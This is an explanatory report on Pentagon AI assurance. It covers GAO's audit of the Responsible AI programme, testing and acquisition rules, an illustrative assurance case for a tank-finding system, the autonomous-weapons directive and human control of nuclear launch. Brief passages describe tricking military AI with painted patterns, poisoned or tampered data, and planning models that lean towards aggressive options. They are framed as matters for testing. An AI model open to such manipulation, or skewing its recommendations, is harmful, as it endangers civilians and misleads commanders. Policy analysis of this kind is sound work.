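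Both sides were arguing mainly about how fast the Pentagon would adopt AI. The more important change for assurance is that the office overseeing Responsible AI now reports to the official in charge of developing new technology. The CDAO was never very independent, because it built and promoted AI as well as overseeing it, but a dispute over an unready system now has to go through that official before it reaches the deputy secretary. Congress has reversed a similar arrangement before. Senior officials reportedly said that reporting to the research chief had "impeded" the influence of the Defense Innovation Unit, and in the NDAA for fiscal year 2024 Congress made that unit's director report directly to the Secretary.

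The office has also had considerable turnover. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Douglas Matty left as CDAO in December 2025 to work on missile defence and that a deputy took over temporarily. Cameron Stanley held the post by September 2026. In fiscal year 2026 the office abolished its chief technology officer's directorate. An official told DefenseScoop that this had "minimal mission impact" because other directorates had their own technical staff.

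### What Hegseth changed in January 2026

Hegseth issued three memoranda on 9 January 2026, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes as a single agenda for adopting AI at wartime speed. One was the Department of War's new AI strategy (2026), subtitled "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". According to GAO's summary of the strategy, Hegseth "clarified" that Responsible AI means using models free from "usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also made objectivity a primary criterion for buying models and told the CDAO to set benchmarks for it.

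Usage policies are the conditions suppliers attach to their models. Anthropic, for instance, refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. Objectivity seems to mean freedom from ideological slant, consistent with the ban on embedded ideological bias that Trump later put in Memorandum 11.

Neither criterion concerns whether a system works. Hegseth's supporters can fairly reply that a supplier's terms of use were never a form of testing, and that elected officials and commanders should decide which lawful missions the military carries out. But a supplier may also restrict a use because its model is bad at it. A buyer who rejects all such restrictions loses a warning from the people who know the model best, and needs stronger tests of its own to compensate.

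Hegseth does not appear to have withdrawn the five principles. In October 2026 GAO still described Responsible AI as the department's way of implementing them and treated the Pathway's division of labour as current. The Pentagon's website now keeps the 2020 announcement in a "historical collection", but that label reflects the page's age and is not evidence that the principles were withdrawn.

The older principles and the newer criteria still fit together awkwardly. "Equitable" and "objective" both concern bias, so officials could reconcile them fairly easily. "Reliable" is harder to reconcile because it calls for "explicit, well-defined uses", and a general-purpose model available for any lawful purpose has no defined set of uses. Hegseth also directed the CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line with the strategy, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon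 AI Use Cases*. That directive lets officials rewrite the tenets and the Pathway without revoking the principles, but it is unclear whether they have started.

### How much AI the programme has to cover

CDAO officials told GAO that, as of February 2026, the department had reported 378 AI use cases, or specific scenarios in which it employs AI. They were still collecting information and thought the true number was probably higher, so the office responsible for overseeing military AI did not have a full list of use cases. Maven, a large use case that began in 2017, detects and identifies objects in imagery and video so that commanders can find them and analysts know where to look.

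The number of use cases is a poor measure of how many people use AI. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its staff access to commercial chatbots. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors are eligible to use it. Google's Gemini was the first model on the portal, and the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. It had planned to add Claude too, until its dispute with Anthropic.

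Use of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, grew quickly. It had 80,000 users in December and 1.5 million in June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). By July it had almost 1.7 million (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), and by September more than 2 million people had used it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Constantin describes the June figure as daily users, but it may well count everyone who had used the portal. In September officials put the number of "power users" at only about half a million (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*).

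All three models have clearance for Impact Level 5, the highest authorisation for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. That clearance covers security, not the accuracy of the models' answers. Vincent reported that the Pentagon expects staff to use its version of ChatGPT for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration, including filling in travel forms. Most of this work is probably low-risk, but a plausible wrong figure in a supply plan could leave a unit short of fuel. Staff use one portal for all of these tasks, so it is mostly up to them to notice which ones carry more risk.

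### What GAO found

Senators asked for the audit in a 2024 committee report that accompanied their version of the NDAA for fiscal year 2025. GAO worked on it from September 2024 to October 2026. It surveyed ten components and asked each about one use case. They were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three agencies that deal with military intelligence, mapping and threats from weapons of mass destruction, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The cases included automatic target recognition and "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks in several steps with little supervision. EconoTimes gives the main results:

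| What respondents reported about their one case | Components out of ten |
|---|---|
| At least one step to apply the governance tenet | 10 |
| Oversight bodies established, or begun, in guidance | 9 |
| Steps to set up oversight activities in guidance | 7 |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 (the other three did not know) |
| Operational risks identified | 6 (the other four had not) |
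| No requirements that matched the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |

The components had made more progress setting up committees than doing the work those committees are supposed to check. The four cases without matching requirements are the most worrying, because requirements determine what testers look for. Without a requirement for fog, the tank-finder could pass every test without being tested in fog. The three respondents who did not know about monitoring may have been the wrong people to ask, but someone close to the system should know.

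Ten cases out of at least 378 is less than 3%, and GAO cautioned that the results do not show how common these problems are across the department. The results also rest on the components' own reports. The survey closed on 14 August 2025, the day Feinberg moved the CDAO, and before GenAI.mil and Hegseth's strategy existed. GAO updated its summaries of the cases until March 2026, but the survey answers are a poor guide to the programme under its new leadership.

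Respondents also described problems that an oversight committee alone could not solve. Bot Mutiny noted that the Marine Corps had reported the Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified networks, where much of the riskiest work takes place. An Air Force respondent complained that suppliers' proprietary models came with too little information about their data, algorithms or characteristics. This directly hinders the "traceable" principle, and the Air Force cannot fix it without the suppliers' help.

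The Working Council, which Hicks had set up to coordinate this work, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, some of it related, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk management. Officials from four components told GAO that they had problems during this gap that collaboration could have eased. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its work under the Pathway, and the Air Force struggled to learn what other components were doing while it built its own oversight. In 2021, Hicks had asked for a plan for the council's future role. The council is meeting again, but it has no charter, and GAO warned that it "is at risk of lapsing again".

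A 2023 memorandum authorised ten Responsible AI positions in the CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist. Only three had been filled by February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reports this figure. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the others or add staff during the restructuring that followed the move to research and engineering. The components have their own Responsible AI staff, but three people is still very few for a division that is supposed to support ten or more large organisations in applying the same principles.

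By April 2026, nearly four years after publishing the Pathway, the department had completed 35 of its 64 lines of effort. That is real progress, but a division with seven empty posts is unlikely to finish the other 29 soon.

### The recommendations and the appeal to Congress

GAO made two recommendations, both for the CDAO to carry out:

- define the Working Council's roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency, which means giving it a charter;
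- take action to address the workforce needs of the Responsible AI programme.

The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations in an email. EconoTimes reported on 24 October that GAO still listed them as open and had set no completion date. The charter should be easy, since it takes a short document and a signature. The second recommendation is hard to reconcile with what CDAO officials told the auditors about leaving the posts empty. It is also loosely worded, so the department could try to satisfy it by moving staff from elsewhere or deciding that it needs fewer than ten people.

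GAO's two recommendations deal with the programme's capacity. Even if the Pentagon carried out both, nobody would have to write the tenets into the requirements for a particular system or monitor it after deployment. A working council and a full staff would make it more likely that someone noticed the missing fog requirement, but the component buying the software would still decide whether to add it.

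GAO also suggested that Congress consider directing the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce, which remained open in May 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. The workforce recommendations probably date from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce. The department does act on some of GAO's advice, and GAO closed an earlier recommendation on AI strategy after the CDAO published a new strategy in November 2023. But writing a strategy is easier than hiring people or getting the services to work together. GAO cannot make the Pentagon do either, though Congress can require both by law.

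## How military AI is tested before use

The Pentagon tests AI mainly through the process it uses for other software, with some extra guidance for AI. The process has five steps, from writing requirements to monitoring the system in use, and several officials control parts of it. But the part of the Pentagon that buys a system makes most of the decisions that matter for AI, such as how accurate a targeting aid has to be and in what weather.

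### From purchase to fielding

The usual route is the Software Acquisition Pathway, which the department set up in 2020 to let programmes release software in small, frequent versions. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September 2026, makes the pathway the preferred route and sets its testing rules.

| Step | What happens | Who signs or decides |
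|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The programme team writes down what the system must do and how to test it | The programme's decision authority approves the plans |
| Developmental testing | Contractor and government engineers look for faults | An official certifies that the system is ready for operational testing; the instruction does not specify which one |
| Operational testing | Testers evaluate the system in realistic missions | The operational test office reports on the programmes it oversees; components evaluate the rest |
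| Authorisation | Specialists assess the risk to networks and data | An authorising official issues an authorisation to operate |
| Monitoring | The component tracks performance in use | The component, with no routine signature |

In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), Lugo and Davis describe a team for the requirements step, led by a programme manager and a lead engineer, with specialists in testing, cybersecurity and contracting. The decision authority approves the team's work at set points and accepts the remaining risk. Rushing this step can cause problems later. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reviews 13 federal AI purchases, including the imagery system Maven. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements so that it could get the system quickly, and then could not hold vendors to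 account for their weekly deliveries. The officials are now writing performance requirements for the models before they award follow-on contracts.

In developmental testing, engineers check under controlled conditions whether the product meets the contract. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who also oversees the CDAO, sets the policy for this step.

Operational testing checks whether the system helps real units do their jobs. Federal law bars major weapons programmes from starting it until the director of the operational test office has approved the test plan in writing. Most AI software is not a major weapons programme, though, and the office oversees only the programmes it designates. Hegseth also cut the office's staff roughly in half in May 2025, according to War on the Rocks. Under the September instruction, operational testers are to accept automated test results and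 data from live use as evidence, if these are realistic enough. That makes sense for software that changes every few weeks, but it means independent testers rely partly on data from the developer's own tools.

How much testing a system needs depends partly on whose lives are at stake. Wallin (2025), of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, points out that uncrewed systems pose a different risk to human life from crewed ones. A drone crash kills no pilot, but a drone that mistakes an ambulance for a tank is as dangerous to the people inside as a crewed aircraft that makes the same mistake.

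An authorising official decides whether software may run on military networks. The evidence includes a list of the software's components, proof that nobody tampered with it, and security test results. A Department of Defense guide adapts this process to AI, from purchase to disposal. The evidence is supposed to cover software safety too, but the process exists mainly to manage cybersecurity risk, so an authorised system may still perform poorly at its task, such as finding tanks. Autonomous weapons need a separate review by senior officials.

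The September instruction adds requirements for every "AI-enabled capability". The component must assess the risks of the particular use, set measurable performance benchmarks, verify before deployment that the results are satisfactory, and keep monitoring them. For the Pentagon, this replaces part of what Trump removed when he rescinded the 2024 framework. But the instruction sets no minimum score, does not specify who decides what is satisfactory, and does not require anyone to switch off a system whose performance later drops. Components can also apply for exceptions, and software in research or prototyping is exempt until it moves into acquisition or operational use.

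### Building a case for the tank-finder

These steps produce test reports, certificates and risk assessments, but someone still has to decide whether together they justify trusting the system. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, April 2025), written by staff of the CDAO and two research organisations, proposes a way to make that decision.

They complained that specialists work separately and miss dangers that cross between fields. A cybersecurity team might look for familiar flaws in a robot's software while a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Neither would notice that a printed pattern held up to the camera could make the robot swerve.

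Kapusta and colleagues propose that developers combine all the evidence in an "assurance case", a structured argument that a claim is true. The top claim is always that the system, when used within its defined scope, will work as intended and create no unacceptable risks at any time in its life. Developers break this down into smaller claims and agree with users, testers and commanders on what evidence each one needs. Then they test, fix and retest the system until these groups accept the case. After the system is fielded, they monitor it and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes, and when they find an unexpected risk.

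The paper has no worked example, so this one is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the top claim is that the tank-finder helps trained crews find tanks in daylight and clear air without an unacceptable risk of attacks on ambulances or other protected vehicles.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| It finds at least nine tanks in ten | Test flights over exposed and hidden tanks, in places missing from the training data | The enemy adopts new camouflage |
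| It labels fewer than one protected vehicle in 1,000 as a tank | About 3,000 independent sightings of ambulances and buses, with no errors | Most of the sightings came from a few flights |
| It warns the crew when the air is no longer clear | Flights into thickening fog with a separate visibility sensor | Smoke blinds the camera without triggering the sensor |
| Crews catch at least nine wrong labels in ten | Simulator trials in which testers insert false labels | Crews in a hurry accept labels without looking |
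| An enemy cannot easily trick it | Attacks by a friendly team using painted patterns and tampered data | The team finds a pattern that works |
| It stays within these limits | A retest after every update, and checks on a sample of labels from real missions | Someone installs an update without a retest |

Writing the case out this way shows that the software and the crew may fail together, which separate reports would hide. An ambulance half hidden under trees, for example, may well fool both. If the software mislabels one ambulance in 1,000 and crews miss one wrong label in ten, the combined risk is one ambulance in 10,000 only if the failures are unrelated. The same condition applies to the safeguards on a nuclear weapon. Testers should therefore try the crews on mistakes the software has really made, which are probably harder to spot than invented ones.

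The framework leaves the hardest decisions to its users. It sets no thresholds, does not specify who accepts the case, and lets developers choose their own methods of assessing risk. A component could follow every step and still settle on a threshold of one ambulance in 50. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programmes need more detail before they can apply the framework. It offers a useful common format for evidence, but its users have no agreed limits to meet, as nuclear engineers do.

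### How well policy covers a targeting system

In a June 2026 study, Lugo and Davis examined whether a programme office could work out what to do from the written rules. They invented two programmes and took both through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway. One was a targeting system that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals, then recommends targets to a human operator. It had to run on equipment near the front, with poor connections. The other, which served as a control, was ordinary software that plans fuel-efficient flights from known data on aircraft, weather and airspace. Any gap that affected both programmes would be a weakness of the pathway in general.

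For each of five concerns, the guidance was rated "explicit" if it gave a direct instruction, such as a required document, a named role or a trigger for a decision. It was rated "partial" if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" if it offered nothing meaningful. For the targeting system, the guidance was explicit on one concern, partial on four and absent on none.

| Concern | Rating | Main gap |
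|---|---|---|
| Testing and assurance | Explicit | The advice specific to AI is in separate CDAO guidance |
| Data and data rights | Partial | No minimum requirements for recording where data came from or how good its labels are |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data and model |
| Management after release | Partial | No set triggers for retraining or fresh authorisation |
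| Human oversight | Partial | No dedicated plan or review point |

The same rules were generally sufficient for the flight planner in all five areas. This suggests that the gaps arise because AI depends on training data and its performance can change without anyone editing the code.

The traceability gap is probably the most serious. If the targeting system picks a wrong target, the programme office may be unable to tell whether the cause was a hacker, poisoned training data, a compromised model or a faulty component from a supplier. It may also be unable to restore a version it knows to be good. Nearly as serious is the lack of triggers for retraining or withdrawing the model, because staff might notice accuracy slipping for months without any rule for when to act. The guidance on monitoring after purchase also comes largely from M-25-22, an OMB memorandum on buying AI. National security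 systems usually follow separate rules, so a targeting programme may not have to follow that guidance.

The explicit rating for testing is weaker than it looks because the pathway's own rules cover testing only in general terms. A programme has to find the CDAO's guidance to learn how to test software whose results vary with conditions. An office that misses this guidance could test the tank-finder like the flight planner, checking only that known inputs give the right outputs.

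The study is limited because one person did all the rating, the programmes were fictional, and the method covered planning but not what happens afterwards. Lugo and Davis also collected their documents in November 2025, so they did not assess the September 2026 instruction. That instruction requires benchmarks to be monitored, which now fills part of the gap in management after release. It also requires a record of models, versions and significant datasets, but only those used "to generate or test software", which may not include the model inside a targeting system. Lugo and Davis recommend a separate branch of the pathway for AI, with required documents on training data, and fixed triggers for retraining, rollback and reauthorisation.

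### Can the Pentagon predict how its AI will perform?

In June 2025, Kuntz argued in *Artificial Intelligence and War* that the Pentagon lacks the tools to predict how its algorithms will behave in a war and does not seem to be building them. Better paperwork would not answer this more basic objection. The report came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

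Kuntz's argument depends on a distinction between accuracy and robustness. An algorithm is accurate if it does a particular job in a particular setting, such as picking out enemy tanks in today's battle. It is robust if it will also work later in similar but not identical conditions. A soldier in the field mostly needs accuracy, but a commander or president deciding whether to authorise a weapon needs a forecast of robustness, because the decision covers battles that have not happened yet. Without that forecast, Kuntz argues, they cannot judge whether the weapon will be effective or its use will comply with the law of war.

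Kuntz imagines software trained to find Russian army camps using photographs of winter exercises, when the trees were bare. The invasion comes in spring, when leaves and good camouflage hide the camps. An enemy can also create such surprises on purpose. For example, a missile that swerved right in every observed test flight could swerve left on the first day of the war. Training on several kinds of data, such as heat, shape and metal content, should help. But even a perfect detector of Russian tanks is of little use if both armies drive them.

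The people using a system also make errors. In one experiment that Kuntz describes, a robot was guiding visitors around a building when the fire alarm went off. Most of them followed it into smoky corridors, past clearly marked emergency exits. This casts doubt on the tank-finder's fourth sub-claim, that crews will catch wrong labels.

Kuntz accepts that individual programmes sometimes have excellent measures, but finds no sign of any that apply across the department. The report recommends that selected combatant commands and a reorganised CDAO develop competing sets of tools, with the most useful chosen after a few years. It also recommends keeping AI out of networks that identify targets and fire on them until the tools exist. More errors could be tolerated in work that people can check without time pressure, such as searching video for possible roadside bombs.

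Official documents partly answer the charge that the Pentagon offers only general principles. In its 2024 guidance, the CDAO already told testers to map how performance changes across operating conditions, a step towards predicting robustness. Kapusta and colleagues had set out their framework two months before the report appeared. Since September 2026, every Pentagon component has had to set benchmarks and check them before deployment, and Trump has ordered standard test methods for national security systems.

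They do not meet the main objection, though. Each component sets its own benchmarks, so two targeting aids that both passed may have faced very different tests. The instruction also requires officials to verify performance, which is easier than forecasting it in a war against an enemy who adapts. The standard methods might close some of the gap, but the government may never publish them. Kuntz may also be asking for something no tool can provide, since nobody can list every trick an enemy might try. In that case it would be sensible to limit where and for how long a system may operate, which Kuntz also recommends for algorithms that learn by pursuing goals.

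Most of the September instruction's AI rules address the separate risk of using AI to write software. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, signed the instruction on 31 August. Developers must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and put it through the same kind of review and security testing as human-written code. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. If an AI tool rewrote the tank-finder's fog warning, for example, an engineer would have to review the change, and the development team would remain accountable for it. These rules are stricter and more specific than those on how well a fielded AI system must perform.

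### Should the services share benchmarks?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and measures that lets buyers compare systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the Pentagon lacks standard, enforceable benchmarks for AI safety, especially for systems with open-ended uses, and proposes a common framework. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* argues that benchmarks should cover judgment as well as speed and accuracy. For instance, a model that helps plan operations may tend to recommend aggressive options, and its users should know about that tendency before a crisis.

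Shared benchmarks would address the problem of components evaluating their own AI systems, but they are hard to design. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined universal tests for AI do not exist yet because AI services are varied and complex. A test of how well a system finds tanks does not measure how well it plans fuel deliveries, so common tests for each type of task are more realistic than one test for everything. A shared test can also lose its value if vendors train on the answers. M-25-22 therefore advises agencies to use test data that the vendor cannot see and that closely resembles the data in real use.

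For now, agencies buying AI mostly learn how to test it on their own. All five agencies that GAO interviewed had trouble deciding how to test AI before and after signing a contract. GAO's detailed cases included four military purchases: Maven, an Air Force chatbot, a targeting aid for an Army combat vehicle, and Project Linchpin, which provides AI infrastructure and testing services to the Army. GAO chose its cases for variety, so they do not show how common each problem is. Some buyers had found good methods. For example, Maven's officials gave several vendors small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger contracts.

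The Pentagon had no rule requiring anyone to record lessons from AI purchases, and neither did the three civilian agencies whose purchases GAO studied. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage struggled to tell different types of dwelling apart. They also expected it to make mistakes in regions that looked different from its training images. They told the vendor how to improve the model but kept no record for the next buyer. GAO recommended that the Pentagon require officials to collect such lessons and share them with other agencies, and the Pentagon agreed.

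### When the vendor keeps changing the model

The methods described so far work less well for general-purpose models, such as the ones on GenAI.mil. Unlike the tank-finder, which does one task and is replaced when its buyer chooses, these models have thousands of uses, and their developers may release new versions every few months.

An assurance case starts from a defined scope, and "any lawful use" is too broad to test. The component would have to build a separate case for each important use, such as summarising reports or drafting supply plans, and either forbid other uses or leave them untested. Kuntz would go further and keep generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, out of firing networks until it makes fewer unpredictable errors. Kuntz expected this advice to stop applying as models improved, and they have improved greatly since June 2025. The case for a ban now depends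 on how often current models fail at a particular military task, which someone would have to measure.

Some of what these models produce, such as plans and predictions, is also hard to verify. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, points out that an operator can in principle check whether a vehicle that software had labelled a tank really was one, and use the answer to retrain the software. But if a commander rejects a model's plan, nobody will find out whether it would have worked.

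Updates make testing harder because results apply only to the version tested. A new version may be better on average but worse at an important task. If an expert needs ten minutes to judge each of 3,000 sample answers, one full test takes 500 hours, and repeating it for monthly updates would occupy about three people full-time. Automated tests can cover questions with known answers with much less expert time. The General Services Administration, which buys for many civilian agencies, told GAO that it runs leading models through a set of performance tests to compare them over time. Lugo and Davis warn that without clear rules, offices may treat a major model change as an ordinary software update and skip the checks.

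It is better to keep the tested version running while the new one goes through the same tests than to avoid retesting by staying on the old version. An office that did the latter would miss improvements and security fixes, and vendors eventually stop supporting old models. Under Memorandum 11, a supplier may not materially modify a system that forces depend on without the government's approval, and an agency could require a retest before giving it. M-25-22 has more detailed provisions for returning to an earlier version and for standards that a new one must meet before deployment. Where that memorandum does not apply, the Pentagon would have to write such terms into its own contracts.

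## Rules on autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

The Pentagon's most detailed AI safeguards apply to weapons that choose their own targets. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires three senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before fielding, unless an exemption applies. Separate commitments keep a human in charge of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, but they are less clear about AI that informs that decision.

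### Which weapons need senior approval

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Such a weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator can watch it and call off an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected.

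Suppose the Army puts the tank-finder into a small drone that dives onto its target and explodes. The weapon is semi-autonomous if the crew marks a tank on a screen and the drone steers itself into it, or if the crew picks a particular column of tanks and the drone chooses among them. It is autonomous if the crew sends the drone to a valley to attack any tank of a certain model, because a model of tank is not a specific group of targets.

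Four kinds of weapon do not need senior approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only equipment;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

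The directive's rules on testing and human judgment still apply to all four. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed craft, mines or software that is not a weapon system. Horowitz, whose office handled the 2023 revision, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems.

Whether the drone needs senior review depends largely on how the Army intends to use it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous even though they can act autonomously, relying only on doctrine and policy to keep them so. The Army could therefore avoid senior review by writing in the manual that crews will select every target. The directive limits this by making the department's buying rules require a written record of why a weapon is exempt, and by barring commanders from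 using an exempt weapon in an autonomous role without approval. But a rule in a manual is a weaker safeguard than building the drone without the ability to act autonomously, especially once the enemy starts jamming the radio link.

### Taking one drone through the reviews

The version that hunts freely in the valley needs both approvals.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
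| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the Vice Chairman |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its controls and the training allow for it |
| Failures | The design minimises them and accounts for risks to "non-targets" | Safeguards and a monitoring regime are in place |
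| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The Army would send its request to the Under Secretary for Policy. A working group from several offices, including legal, testing, AI and acquisition, would then gather the evidence. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that the group helps "put the paper package together" and that the senior reviewers make the decision.

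The Army might limit each flight to 30 minutes over one valley in clear daylight. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an attack within its limits must end the attack or get further input from an operator. A drone that flew into fog would have to get input from its crew, or end the attack if the enemy had jammed its radio. The reviewers would also have to verify that the design accounts for the risk to ambulances.

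The Army would need both approvals again if it later sent the drone to hunt in forests, added lorries to its targets or substantially changed its algorithm. This rule partly addresses the problem of AI that keeps changing, although the directive does not specify how large a change counts as substantial. Sending a prototype into battle counts as fielding, so the Army could not skip the review by calling the drone an experiment.

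In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary can waive both reviews at the request of any of the four officials who conduct them. The testing rules still apply under a waiver, but the directive does not limit how long a waiver can last.

It is hard to tell how much effect the review process has. The Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review, according to Breaking Defense. In 2023 a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The threat of review may have discouraged weak proposals, or the services may have kept their weapons within the exemptions.

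### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Under the directive, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on what the weapon is doing, and procedures for switching its functions on and off. The services must also certify that operators are trained to exercise this judgment.

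The phrase does not specify who must exercise the judgment, when, or how much is enough. Choosing when and where to launch the drone might be enough if the commander knows that a valley holds only enemy armour, but probably not if the drone is sent over a road full of refugees. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that called "appropriate" a "flexible term" because no fixed level of judgment suits every situation.

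Officials had practical reasons not to require a "human in the loop", which usually means that a person approves each attack. If 20 missiles approach a ship within 40 seconds, a crew that has to approve every shot has an average of two seconds for each. Jamming can also cut the link between a drone and its operator, who then cannot approve an attack. In War on the Rocks, a former official whose office rewrote the directive cites the war in Ukraine as evidence that AI-enabled weapons are necessary because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones.

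The same former official recalls that people misread the original directive. Some campaigners thought the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many inside the department believed it prohibited autonomous weapons. Lawfare notes that the directive bans no type of weapon and only determines which ones need extra review. The 2023 revision added a flow chart and the working group to make this clearer, and one official called it "a clarification, not a major change", according to the Department of Defense.

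Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive does not make clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides, and that the revision replaced "shall" with "will" in places. The change of verb matters little for the senior reviews, where the 2023 text uses "must". The complaint about vagueness is stronger, because two careful officials could disagree about the valley drone without either misreading the rule. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that requires "meaningful human control". That phrase would also need interpretation, but a treaty would bind governments, which a department's own directive cannot do.

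The vagueness probably matters least in a senior review, where three officials have to apply the phrase to one weapon with the evidence in front of them. It matters more for exempt weapons, because the service that wants the weapon may be the only one deciding what is appropriate.

### The update Trump ordered

In Memorandum 11, the White House gave Hegseth until 3 September 2026 to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. By early December there was no public sign of a new version, so it is unclear whether one exists or what it would change. If Hegseth has not issued one, the 2023 text still applies.

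The memorandum gives little guidance on what the update should say. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must fit the memorandum's four pillars, which include both assurance and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Officials could use that wording to justify tighter or looser reviews. They must also decide how to handle Responsible AI, because the 2023 text requires AI in weapons to follow the Responsible AI Pathway, and Hegseth has since redefined the term.

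Outsiders disagree about how much needs to change. Tan favours updating the definitions rather than replacing them. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat a whole "kill chain" (the linked sensors, software and weapons that find and strike a target) as a weapon system. That would address a gap. If one program picks out a tank, another ranks it as a priority and a third assigns a missile, a review of the missile alone could miss an error in the first program.

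Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was long enough to analyse the risks and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly-fire incidents. He warned that an adversary might deliberately trigger such accidents in hastily fielded systems, and that an accident could lead a host country to restrict US access to bases or airspace.

The reviewers may soon have much more work. In September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that a memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The milestones Vincent lists include nominating a commander and consulting Congress, but none concerns weapons reviews.

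### Human control of nuclear launch

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a "human in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former official Chris McGuire recalls that when he suggested such a commitment at the White House in 2021, Pentagon staff were puzzled that anyone would need it. France and the United Kingdom made similar commitments in 2022. According to Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), the three governments' joint paper to the United Nations that year promised human control without mentioning AI.

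On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their understanding is non-binding and has no means of verification. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that it was narrower than the 2022 commitment and not really an agreement, but still a success because both governments published the same sentence. China rarely makes any commitment on nuclear policy.

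In section 1638 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated a policy that no use of AI for strategic deterrence should weaken the rule that carrying out a president's decision about using nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*. The 2024 framework had turned the posture review's promise into a prohibition, but Trump rescinded it. The statement of policy has become more important since then because a president cannot revoke a statute. A statement of policy is still weaker than a ban, and a 2026 Senate proposal would bar AI from launch decisions.

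### AI that decides, advises or supplies warnings

The three commitments cover different parts of the process that leads to a launch.

| Role of AI | 2022 posture review | Biden–Xi understanding | NDAA statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides on a launch or carries it out | Covers both | Covers the decision | Requires human action to carry out the President's decision |
| Advises on whether or how to strike | Keeps a human involved in critical steps | Does not cover it | Does not appear to cover it |
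| Supplies warning data | Keeps a human involved if the data are critical to the decision | Does not cover it | Does not appear to cover it |

Directive 3000.09 does not fill the gap, because warning sensors and planning software are not weapon systems.

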